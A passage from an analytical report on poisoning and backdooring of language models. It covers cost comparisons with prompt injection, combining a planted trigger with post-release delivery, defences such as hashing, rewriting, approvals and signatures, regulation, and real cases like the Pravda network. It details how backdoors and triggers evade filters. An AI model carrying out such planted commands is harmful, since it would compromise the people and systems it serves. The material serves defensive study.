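A simple model puts the two attacks on the same scale. Suppose that each attempt on a live model costs c and succeeds with probability s, so one success costs c/s on average. A poisoner pays C once, and the attack then has to pass four steps:

- p₁, enough planted text gets into the corpus
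- p₂, the model learns the backdoor
- p₃, the backdoor survives post-training
- p₄, the model produces the payload on a given use

If the victims supply the trigger themselves, each use costs the attacker nothing. After N uses, the expected number of successes is N·p₁·p₂·p₃·p₄, and both attacks cost the same per success when

N = C·s / (c·p₁·p₂·p₃·p₄)

This example assumes that C is $100,000, or about 0.8 cents for each of the 12.6 million comments, and that a live attempt costs $1. It sets p₁ and p₂ at 0.5 and p₃ at 0.4, which are guesses, and p₄ at 0.5, which is close to Hu and colleagues' result for company file paths. C already accounts for the 0.13%, and p₁ reflects doubt about whether the estimate holds for a particular developer's crawler and filters. With these values, the backdoor has a 10% chance of reaching the finished product, and each use has a 5% chance of success overall.

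| Model under live attack | Success per attempt | Cost per success | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | $500 | 4,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 1.5% | $68 | 30,000 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | about 17% | $6 | 350,000 |

The last two success rates are calculated from the figures for 15 attempts as if each attempt were independent, which probably understates them. For Opus 5, the same method gives 0.13% instead of the measured 0.2%, because every attempt fails in some scenarios. The Nemotron figure also comes from a different set of tests.

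The break-even point rises and falls with s, so poisoning becomes more attractive as developers get better at stopping live attacks. The break-even point depends just as much on the guessed probabilities. For Opus 5, the attacker would break even after about 550 uses if p₁, p₂ and p₃ were all 0.9, and after 400,000 if all three were 0.1.

Four thousand uses might not take long. If 1,000 engineers at a company each give an agent 20 tasks a day, and 1% of those tasks mention the trigger path, the total would reach 4,000 in 20 days. But by then the agent would have written the malicious command about 2,000 times in plain view. If each use carries a chance h that somebody notices and blocks the command, the backdoor lasts about 1/h uses on average. For that average to reach 4,000 uses, h could be no higher than about 1 in 4,000.

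Counting successes also makes poisoning look better than it is, because many attackers need only one success, on the right machine. On these assumptions, a poisoning attempt costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of producing a working backdoor, so each working backdoor costs $1 million on average, compared with $500 for a single success against Opus 5. A spy with a particular target would pay that much more only if live attacks wouldn't work on that target, for instance because the agent never processes text from outside the company or works in a setting like the one where Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. The company-path backdoor needs no incoming message, although the agent must still be able to connect to the attacker's server.

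The comparison also depends on the payload. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers looks like a poor investment. Pretraining poison at 0.1% failed to plant one in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and a person who only wants harmful answers can switch to whichever model is cheapest to jailbreak. A backdoor that produces gibberish looks like a much better investment, since an attempt using 6,300 comments would cost about $50. Graf and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use one to stop a model from giving useful answers whenever a certain phrase comes up. No jailbreak can do this, because a jailbreak affects only the attacker's own conversation. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would pay about $5,000 on average for censorship that reaches every user of the model.

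A supplier who uploads tampered weights gets a much better return than the web publisher. Testing the model before upload brings the first three probabilities close to 1, and eight attempts to get past a scanner would cost under $400 at ProjectDiscovery's prices. If p₄ is also close to 1, the break-even point against a model as easy to inject as Nemotron is about 70 uses. The difficulty is finding enough people who will install a stranger's model and give it access to something valuable.

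### Combining the two attacks

An attacker can also plant a backdoor before training and deliver its trigger after release, in text that the model processes for someone else. Developers train models to ignore commands hidden in data, but the trigger contains no command. It can be a short, meaningless string in a log file or on a web page, because the model learned the harmful action in training. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss the trigger, and a good score on a prompt injection benchmark wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

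Hu and colleagues tested this combination with their rare-string trigger, which produced the command in 1.8% of single answers from their largest agent. Where they put the string made little difference. When they inserted it at a random point in the user's request, 12.5% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 tries, compared with 10.5% when they put it in a block of attached text. The attacker therefore needs to know that the agent will receive the text, but not exactly how. A language model judged that 93.7% of the commands would have worked if run.

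The attacker has to pay for each delivery of the trigger, but can first type the trigger into the released model to check whether the backdoor exists, and spend nothing more if it doesn't. If it does exist and each delivery costs $1, a 1.8% success rate means each success costs about $56, compared with $500 for ordinary injection against Opus 5. Each delivery therefore saves about $8 compared with getting the same expected number of successes by ordinary injection. If the backdoor had only a 10% chance of forming, the expected saving is 80 cents per delivery, and the attacker recovers the initial $100,000 after about 125,000 deliveries. Breaking even would take about 4.6 million deliveries against GPT-5.6 Sol and would never happen against Nemotron, where ordinary injection is already cheaper.

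These figures compare a research model's backdoor with a commercial model's resistance to injection, so they show only relative costs. The 1.8% rate is the most uncertain figure, because the rate rose with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiments. If that trend continued until a rare string worked as often as the company paths did, the break-even point against Opus 5 would fall to about 4,000 deliveries, the same as when the victim supplies the trigger.

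Delivering the trigger also exposes the attacker again, because investigators could find the live page or message that contains it. An operator could defeat a rare trigger by stripping unusual strings from everything an agent processes. That filter would not stop a trigger made of the company's own file paths, since the agent needs those to do its work.

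## Controls on the integrity of data and weights

Operators can contain some of the damage from a poisoned model, but developers would rather prevent the poisoning. Many standard security measures don't prevent it because they protect secrecy. Encryption, for example, stops outsiders from reading a dataset but doesn't remove poisoned data already in it.

Developers need training data with integrity, meaning that it comes from a source people can trust and that nobody has changed it unexpectedly on the way. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency with partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, quotes a definition that covers both. Hashes, signatures and logs can establish that nobody has changed the data, but they can't show that the text was harmless when it first arrived.

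### Detecting changes to a dataset

Hashes stop split-view poisoning, because the downloader discards any image that no longer matches the hash the publisher recorded.

A hash check also rejects images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had the original copies of 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018, and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images. A looser "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes such as resizing, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check.

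Hashes also depend on an honest publisher, because an image that was already poisoned when the publisher hashed it will pass every later check. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of dataset contents, similar to the logs that record website certificates. With such a log, a compromised publisher could not give different versions to different people without leaving evidence.

The NSA guide applies the same idea to a developer's own storage. It recommends an append-only database in which whoever changes the data signs the change. The developer verifies the database's certificate before each training run and aborts the run if the check fails. This would expose a hacker who altered stored documents without a valid key, but not an employee who added poisoned documents through the normal process.

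For Wikipedia snapshots, the defense is to make an attacker's edit survive for longer. Carlini and colleagues found that moderators of the English edition took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If Wikimedia copied the articles in random order over 24 hours, the attacker could not predict when an article's turn would come, and the protected share would be about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. The researchers estimate that moderators would catch 90% of bad edits with a one-day delay, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay. Neither method would stop subtle edits that look valid to a moderator, and both work less well on articles that few people watch. Random ordering is also less effective if an attacker uses several accounts to restore edits that moderators have reverted.

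### Filtering text from the open web

A web crawl has no original version to compare against, so hashes can't help until the crawler has collected the pages. The NSA guide suggests relying on consensus, for instance by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. This would stop an attacker who bought one domain, but not one who posted the same claim in thousands of comment sections. It would also discard much accurate text that appears only once.

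Graf and colleagues propose three measures aimed at planted comments, none of which they tested:

- Text extraction could remove comments or filter them separately from the main article.
- Developers could give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account.
- Developers could compare successive crawls of a page and flag new text from users.

The second measure appears to remove little data. If 3.4% of pages have comments and, on the uncertain count given earlier, 23% of those accept anonymous posts, the dropped pages would amount to about 0.8% of the crawl. The attacker would then have to register accounts or publish poisoned pages on their own site. None of the three measures would stop an attacker who edits Wikipedia.

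Giving a source less weight works because it reduces the number of poisoned documents. If a developer keeps a fraction w of the pages with comments, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to post about

250 / (0.719 × 0.055 × w)

comments. Keeping a tenth of the pages raises the number from 6,300 to 63,000. Adding clean text has no such effect. The NSA guide advises developers to "outnumber" the poisoned samples with additional data so that the model forgets them, provided there are few of them. That advice came out five months before Souly and colleagues reported that 20 times as much clean text did not protect their largest model. It may still help against poison that has no trigger.

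Quality classifiers catch some poison by accident, mostly gibberish and badly written pages. A classifier trained to recognize poison could be stricter, because false alarms do less harm when filtering data than when scanning finished models. An 11-trillion-token corpus holds about 6.5 billion documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Wrongly discarding 1% of them would lose 65 million, which a developer who already rejects most of the crawl could accept. If the classifier caught 99% of the poison, 25,000 poisoned documents would have to reach it for 250 to get through. But it is hard to know what poison looks like. A classifier could learn to spot a strange string followed by random characters, but Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated a false technical convention.

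Deduplication had no effect in Graf and colleagues' tests, probably because their filter compared whole pages, and the same comment can appear below many different articles. Comparing passages would catch identical comments, but an attacker can easily use a language model to write a different version for each page.

### Rewriting the training data

Rewriting doesn't require the developer to recognize the poison. In the paraphrasing tests by Graf and colleagues described earlier, it removed nearly all of the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies.

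In poison meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful answers survived rewriting in 70% of documents, but the trigger rarely did. Rewriting therefore broke the backdoor, and ordinary safety training can act directly on the harmful text that remained. A trigger with a meaning of its own, such as a company's name in a file path, might survive more often because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

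Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested rewriting on fine-tuning data, in work funded by the US contractor Leidos. Their method gives the rewriting model some safe examples to imitate. For each training example x, it searches a collection of harmless prompts for the k most similar ones, b₁ to b_k. It then passes them to the rewriting model R along with a safety instruction s:

x̂ = R(s, b₁, …, b_k, x)

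The developer trains on the rewritten example x̂ instead of x. The researchers poisoned four open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, using five kinds of backdoor that unlock harmful answers. The table shows the average success rate across all of them.

| Defense | When it acts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with safe examples | Before training | 30.7% |
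| Three kinds of rewriting without them | Before training | 40.2% to 42.9% |
| CROW, which penalizes unstable internal processing | During training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens | While the model answers | 49.0% |

Rewriting was also fast. In a timing test on the largest model, it increased the total time from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, or 38.5%, while CleanGen took almost 34 minutes. Fine-tuning on rewritten data did not lower the models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks.

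They also repeated Bowen and colleagues' experiment with harmful answers and no trigger. Averaged over the four models, the score for harmful compliance rose from 13% to 69% after training on the poisoned data, but only to 31% with rewriting. Simple paraphrasing did not help the two Llama models.

A backdoor that still works 30.7% of the time is serious, so rewriting can only be one layer of a defense. The attacks in the test were also fairly easy to counter, because a rewriting model can recognize an answer to a harmful request. It would have more trouble with a weak security setting in otherwise normal code. Halloran and Bhatt prove that adding safe examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but their proof depends on the examples being safe and doesn't quantify the benefit.

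The developer also has to trust the rewriting model, which could poison every example if someone had tampered with it. Halloran and Bhatt used a publicly shared model with its refusals removed, probably because an ordinary model would refuse to process harmful text. Such models are a plausible way to spread backdoors, so a company using the method would do better to remove the refusals itself.

### Approval, logs and repeatable training

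Filters and rewriting do little against an insider who can change the data after those steps or edit the weights. The simplest control is to require a second person's approval for any change to training data, code, reward definitions or saved weights. This stops a single disgruntled engineer, or a hacker who has stolen one engineer's password. It fails if two people cooperate, if an executive can order the approval, or if the second person approves without reviewing the change. Companies that let AI agents write training code also have to decide who counts as the second person, because when an engineer approves a change by an agent they are running, only one person has judged it.

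Logs let someone check afterwards what happened. If the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data, code and random seeds used in between, an auditor can rerun part of the training and compare the result. Rerunning everything would double the cost, but a random sample is affordable. Suppose the log divides training into 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 50, which adds 5% to the computing bill. The chance of catching an insider who tampered with m segments is about

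1 − (1 − m/1000)⁵⁰

The chance of detecting the tampering is over 99% if it is spread over 100 segments but only 5% if it is confined to one. A second check takes less computation and would always catch an insider who replaced the weights file between two segments. It compares the hash of the weights at the end of one segment with the hash at the start of the next, which should be equal.

Repeating a run exactly is difficult, because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The auditor has to allow for small discrepancies, and a careful insider might hide a small edit among them. Repeating the run also can't reveal poisoned data, because the same poisoned data will produce the same poisoned model.

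Software companies face a similar problem with programs they assemble from other people's code. The framework Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how well a company can prove how it built its software. The lowest level with any requirements calls for a record of the build. Higher levels require a separate build service to create and sign the record, and then enough isolation that the engineers who start a build can't forge it. If a developer treated training as a kind of build, the record would list the data, code and starting weights. Checking it would expose an insider who substituted a model trained on a private machine, but a model trained on poisoned data would still have a valid record.

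### What a signature proves

A developer can also sign the finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a method for hashing every file in a release and signing the list of hashes. Anyone with the developer's public key can then confirm that the files, including accompanying ones such as the chat template, have not changed since signing. A company's own servers can run the same check before loading a model, which would block the file swap that Forethought worries about.

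A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose a contractor adds 200 poisoned examples to a company's instruction data to plant a backdoor, and signs the change as the NSA guide recommends. The company records the new version's hash, trains a model on that version and signs the model. A customer who checks the signature correctly learns that the model came from the company and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but the model still contains the backdoor.

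| Event | Does the signature check fail? |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model on a download site | Yes |
| An insider swaps the file after signing | Yes, if the servers check before loading |
| An insider edits the weights before signing | No |
| A contractor poisons the training data | No |
| The attacker has the signing key | No |

The signatures would still be useful once somebody found the backdoor, because they would show who added the 200 examples and which models had trained on them. The prospect of being identified might also deter the contractor from adding the examples.

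The same limit applies to other kinds of certificate. The guide recommends content credentials, signed records of where a piece of media came from and who edited it, but it quotes a warning that such metadata can't show whether the content is "true". It also suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their models are free from known compromised data, which would not cover a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

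A developer's signature also stops matching when someone modifies the weights, for example by quantizing or fine-tuning the model, and the user then has to trust whoever made the copy. A user with the official weights can often check a quantized copy by repeating the conversion with the same software and settings and comparing the files. Repeating a fine-tuning run is much harder, and usually impossible without the data used for it.

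### Limiting what a poisoned agent can do

The remaining controls are for cases where some poison gets through. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent that edits documentation doesn't need anyone's login keys, and it can probably work without unrestricted internet access. If the agent could contact only approved servers, the command that Hu and colleagues planted could not download its script.

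A company can also require a person or a separate program to approve risky actions, such as sending data outside the company or changing permissions. It has to keep such requests rare so that people don't approve them automatically. These limits work the same way against backdoors and prompt injections, so the company doesn't have to know which attack it faces. They don't prevent harm the agent can do within its ordinary job, such as writing insecure code or giving a slanted recommendation.

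The NSA guide suggests having several different models reach a consensus, since poisoning may affect only some of them. This defends well against someone who tampered with one company's weights, but less well against planted web text, because models from different companies may have trained on the same pages.

The guide also advises operators to watch for changes in a system's behavior. According to the guide, a gradual decline is more likely to come from changing inputs, while an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack. A backdoor may produce neither sign, since it may activate only once.

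### What governments require and developers have adopted

The US guidance is voluntary. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced the NSA guide, only encourages federal agencies, defense companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guide mainly addresses organizations that use AI, and it calls filtering malicious text out of web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" for which nobody can yet prescribe exact methods. It recommends that organizations unable to vet web-crawled data not use it until there are better ways to establish trust. NIST's taxonomy, also voluntary, gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary for attacks and mitigations.

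The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, according to paragraph 5 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment has delayed this duty until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

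Paragraph 5 begins by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties", so it is unclear how far the duty covers an employee who misuses legitimate access. The European Commission's report on the draft law, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, says that the requirement applies to a whole AI system and that a model alone is not a system. A firm that builds recruitment software on someone else's open-weight model could therefore have to guard against poisoning in training data it has never had access to.

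Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the amendment did not delay, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Outsiders can learn from a summary what kinds of sources a model was trained on, but they can't use it to find 250 bad documents. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in Article 55, which covers the cybersecurity of these models, and in Article 15. Technical standards may settle some of the details, and a draft European standard for high-risk systems covers both kinds of poisoning (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*).

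Developers have adopted these controls unevenly. For example, some image datasets came out without hashes even after Carlini and colleagues' warning. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun requiring two people to authorize access to model weights, as part of a set of protections aimed mainly at theft. That rule would also hinder an insider who wanted to overwrite the weights, but it wouldn't necessarily cover the training data. A company could test its protection against file swaps by giving an outside team an ordinary engineer's access and asking it to replace a model with a harmless marked copy, then seeing whether anyone notices.

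## Whether training-time poisoning is a practical threat

Developers need some idea of how likely an attack is, because filtering, rewriting and second approvals take time and money. Nobody has publicly shown that an outsider planted a backdoor in a major commercial model through its training data. Skeptics think this is because the attack is impractical, but researchers who study poisoning reply that a well-made backdoor would go unnoticed.

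### The skeptical case

Skeptics mainly doubt that attackers have enough access. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that most poisoning research assumes a level of access that attackers rarely have. Large developers typically don't disclose their training data, even for open-weight models such as Llama. They also clean the text they take from the web and supervise the people who write and label post-training data.

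Surveys of practitioners support this to some extent. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Those who thought poisoning was irrelevant to their work most often explained that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners, and 71.6% said that third parties had no access to their training data.

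An attacker can add to a dataset without being able to read it. In the 2023 survey, at least 42% of practitioners with closed data took some of it from public sources, and about 17% took more than half of it from them. These surveys cover companies that use all kinds of machine learning, but developers of large language models rely much more heavily on the web.

The 2023 survey also found that researchers overestimated how much training data an attacker could change. Most of the poisoning papers it examined assumed 10% to 30%, but few of the companies left that much open to outsiders. Souly and colleagues have since weakened this objection by planting a backdoor with 250 documents. The objection still has some force for more harmful payloads, since the strongest command planted in an agent took about 500,000 documents.

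He and colleagues also doubt that planted behavior persists, because an attacker who poisons one stage of training has no control over the later ones. Preference training can overwrite what a model learned from poisoned instruction data, and even good examples in a user's prompt can counteract it. In later experiments, clean fine-tuning removed most of the company preference that Graf and colleagues planted, but it left the command planted by Hu and colleagues in place. Neither attackers nor developers can therefore be sure whether a backdoor will survive later training.

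One argument against training-time poisoning being a practical threat is that attackers have easier options. In the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a technology journalist describes spending 20 minutes on a web page that falsely ranked him first among hot-dog-eating reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours. That is far too fast for a new training run, so despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search and not in their training data.

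Many of the backdoors that researchers have studied also do little harm by themselves. A model that writes gibberish or switches to German is useful for measurement, but few attackers would want either result. The skeptics' argument is weakest on how far an attack could spread, because 48.1% of the practitioners in the 2023 survey fine-tune models that someone else built. One tampered model could reach many companies whose own data is closed to outsiders.

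### The case for taking the threat seriously

Researchers who take the threat seriously first point out how little an attacker needs. Anthropic, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, calls writing 250 malicious documents "trivial" compared with writing millions. Graf and colleagues' study of planted comments appeared more than a year after He and colleagues asked for realistic tests of how poison could enter a dataset. It partly answers the objection about access, because its attacker has no more access than any web user.

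Filtering may also be a weaker defense than skeptics assume. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well three published sets of poisoned data and their clean originals survived public filtering systems. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. However, two of the three sets contained movie reviews and preference data, which an attacker would be more likely to plant in a fine-tuning set than on the web.

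Some attackers may still choose poisoning over easier attacks because they want to reach people who will never visit their pages. Graf and colleagues describe one attacker who wants to reach a future model's users through the model and another who wants to make the model itself worse, neither of which a jailbreak can do. Attackers also gain more from poisoning when a model can act. A planted command is harmless text in a chatbot's answer, but an agent with login keys might run it.

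Governments are beginning to use language models for sensitive work. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon is adopting commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil, and those models are trained partly on public text. It cites the 250-document experiment, demonstrations of prompt injection and a Russian propaganda network as examples of the danger. These are reasons for concern, but none is a case of a military model being poisoned.

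Smaller systems might be easier targets than ChatGPT or Gemini. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial developers' filtering makes their models hard to poison, and that hospitals, banks and government agencies often use narrower datasets with fewer security checks. But an attacker would usually need access to those datasets, because their contents don't come from the open web.

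Secrecy about training data keeps attackers from learning what a developer collects, but it also prevents customers from looking for poison. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 government meeting on software supply chains complained that they couldn't tell what companies were doing with data because the training sets weren't public. They thought a list of the information behind each model would be valuable.

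### The Pravda network

Cases outside the laboratory are easy to misread because a chatbot that repeats a planted claim may have learned it in training or found it through a search. An attempt at training-time poisoning succeeds only if it gets text into a training corpus and that text changes how the model behaves.

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in enormous quantities. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined "LLM grooming" describe influencing chatbots as the network's "potential intent". DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that investigates influence operations, considers that aim almost certain.

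Most of the early evidence concerned search. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles, user-written notes on X posts, and chatbots' answers. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. News coverage blurred the difference between search and training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline but to "retrieved data" in its passage on NewsGuard.

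Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. In April 2025 they ran each of 13 prompts about Kremlin claims 32 times across four chatbots, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support a false claim. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a claim in order to debunk it.

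All 34 answers came from prompts about narrow claims that few reputable outlets had covered. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of manipulation and conclude that the cause was a "data void", a subject on which a search finds little except unreliable pages. That explains how the links got into the answers, but not whether anyone intended them to, since someone flooding the web with false stories would also have the most success on subjects that nobody else covers. The study is also small, because it used only 13 prompts and repeating them doesn't add new subjects.

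A year later, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provided evidence about training. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To find out whether a model had absorbed propaganda of this kind, the investigators gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of known articles and let it continue. This tests what is in the weights, because a base model completing text cannot search the web.

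The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab used older material:

- An article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced it almost word for word.
- A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. The model reproduced this almost word for word as well.
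- Articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages, but the model reproduced none of the text that the investigators tried.
- Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms. Common Crawl had stored empty pages, because the sites load their text with scripts that its crawler doesn't run.

These tests show that state propaganda has reached the weights of a major model, but not that the model's answers became more favorable to Russia or China, since a model can recite an article without favoring its views in other answers. RT also writes for human readers, so its article may not have been an attempt at poisoning. The Doppelgänger result is weaker evidence than it looks, because models recite text best when it appears many times in their training data and could fail to reproduce an article that appeared only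 once.

DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models. The second claim goes further than the evidence. A monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so 40,000 articles would be 0.002% of one crawl even if they all appeared in it. The number of articles is far more than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments, but those experiments are a poor comparison because the articles cover many subjects and have no trigger. A closer comparison is Graf and colleagues' experiment, which planted a preference for a company at a similar poison rate. The preference mostly faded in their largest model after fine-tuning, even though the planted texts all pushed one narrow comparison, unlike the Pravda articles. The network is most likely to skew a model on an obscure subject where its articles are most of what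 exists.

### Activists, artists and older cases

Some people openly try to poison AI models. Poison Fountain, a service dating from December 2025, generates flawed text and code that website owners can serve to AI crawlers. According to Futurism, one of The Register's sources claimed that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If the claim is true, some of them might know a good deal about how those companies filter their data.

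Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found errors in 68%, including invented facts and code with broken logic. They then searched Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 and found 14 of the service's pages. They also found 495 pages from Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated pages, and 55 from a similar trap on a blogger's site. The tools' own developers ran all three sources. The only independent Poison Fountain site the researchers could check had no pages in the archive.

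Text from one of these tools has reached a released training corpus. Zhang and colleagues searched two crawls' worth of FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. The page was nonsense, but FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence. The result fits the researchers' tests, in which about 3% of archived maze pages passed FineWeb's filters. The two crawls had collected 36 such pages, so about one should have survived.

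One nonsense page in 443 million will not change a model, and the 14 Poison Fountain pages probably won't either. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues worked because they all taught the same link between a trigger and a payload. Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, with different mistakes and no common trigger, so its output resembles general data corruption, which does damage only when it makes up a meaningful share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of Poison Fountain's output.

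Poison Fountain's code is more worrying than its text. When Zhang and colleagues ran the code through the filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model, 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. The filters check the form of code, and nearly all of these files were valid. Text survival varied widely between corpora, at 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% under three sets of filters. Using a language model to catch the errors wouldn't be an easy fix, because six models the researchers tried agreed poorly with human reviewers. But the code result assumes that someone uploads the files to public repositories, where flawed code is already common.

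Artists have their own tools, such as Nightshade, which makes small changes to a picture that mislead an image model trained on it. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt an image model's response to a particular prompt. Other researchers found that such protections weaken when developers adapt their training or enlarge the pictures first. The downloads show that many people were interested in trying Nightshade, but not how many altered images entered a commercial model's training data or what effect they had.

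Older systems that kept learning from their users were easier to attack, because anyone could write to them and the effects appeared quickly. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) describes how an attacker could corrupt a victim's spam filter by sending emails that it then learns from, and cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that users corrupted in a coordinated effort. A large language model's weights usually stay fixed between training runs, so an attacker using the same tactic would have to wait much longer to see whether it worked.

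Another survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), describes poisoning as something attackers already do and as industry's biggest worry about machine learning. But only two of the 139 practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues in 2022 described poisoning. One answer was vague. In the other, a partner company's staff who felt threatened by automation had stalled or sabotaged the labeling of training data. Those workers already had access, like the ByteDance intern accused of sabotage. A third respondent described a malware detector that got worse after one family of malware came to dominate its training data, but blamed a badly configured filter, not an attacker.

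| Case | Did someone try to poison a model? | Did the material reach training data? | Did training on it change behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Probably | In Common Crawl; unknown for any model | Unknown; chatbots cite it through search |
| RT article | No evidence of it | Yes, in Llama 3.1 | The model can recite it |
| Poison Fountain | Yes, openly | 14 pages in Common Crawl; unknown for any model | Unknown, and unlikely at this scale |
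| Nepenthes | Mainly tries to waste crawlers' time | One page in FineWeb | No reason to expect it |
| Nightshade | Yes, by artists | Unknown for commercial models | In experiments |
| Tay | Yes, by its users | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotaged labels | Yes, by hired workers | Yes | Yes, according to one survey answer |
| Hot-dog page | No, it reached chatbots through search | Not needed | No |

Every case in the table that clearly affected a deployed system involved either people with access to the data or a system that learned directly from the public. Attempts to poison large language models have reached the web archives and, in one harmless case, a finished corpus. None of these cases involved a trigger, so they are poor evidence about whether a skilled attacker could plant a backdoor.

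### What the absence of known cases shows

The lack of a confirmed backdoor is some evidence that none exists, but its weight depends on how likely people would be to find one. Let d be the chance that the public would have learned by now of a working backdoor in a major model, if one existed. Hearing of none multiplies the odds that one exists by 1 − d. The table starts from an assumed 10% chance that such a backdoor exists.

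| Chance that the public would have learned of it | Chance that one exists, given the silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Some kinds of poison are likely to be noticed. If a popular model wrote gibberish whenever someone mentioned a well-known company, users would complain within hours. A strong political slant with no trigger would also show up in ordinary use, although people might argue about whether anyone had planted it. An absence of such reports is therefore good evidence against conspicuous poison in widely used models.

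For a backdoor with a rare trigger, d depends mostly on how often the attacker uses it. If each use has a chance h of someone noticing, the chance of discovery after N uses is

1 − (1 − h)ᴺ

If each use of a backdoor had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it, ten uses would give about a 1% chance of discovery, while 5,000 uses would give more than 99%. The lack of reported backdoors is therefore evidence against one that criminals use every day, but almost none against one that an intelligence service is saving for a single target or that nobody has used yet.

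Finding a harmful behavior in a model might not show whether someone planted it. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned certain political subjects, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say for certain whether that was deliberate.

However, a lack of evidence can never make a hidden backdoor more likely. It lowers the chance in every row of the table, even if only slightly. Treating it as a sign of how well attackers hide makes the claim that a backdoor exists impossible to test. The reasons to think one might exist have to come from elsewhere, such as the laboratory results and the known attempts.

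Failed attempts should be easier to find than working backdoors. An attacker who poisons web text has to leave it public until a crawler arrives, and Common Crawl then keeps a copy. Carlini and colleagues searched for past use of the expired-domain attack on image datasets and found only a speculator showing advertisements on such domains. Activists' pages turned up because the activists had advertised them. Pages that an attacker kept quiet about would be harder to find, especially if they came from a service like Poison Fountain, which rarely generates the same document twice, leaving investigators little fixed text to search for.

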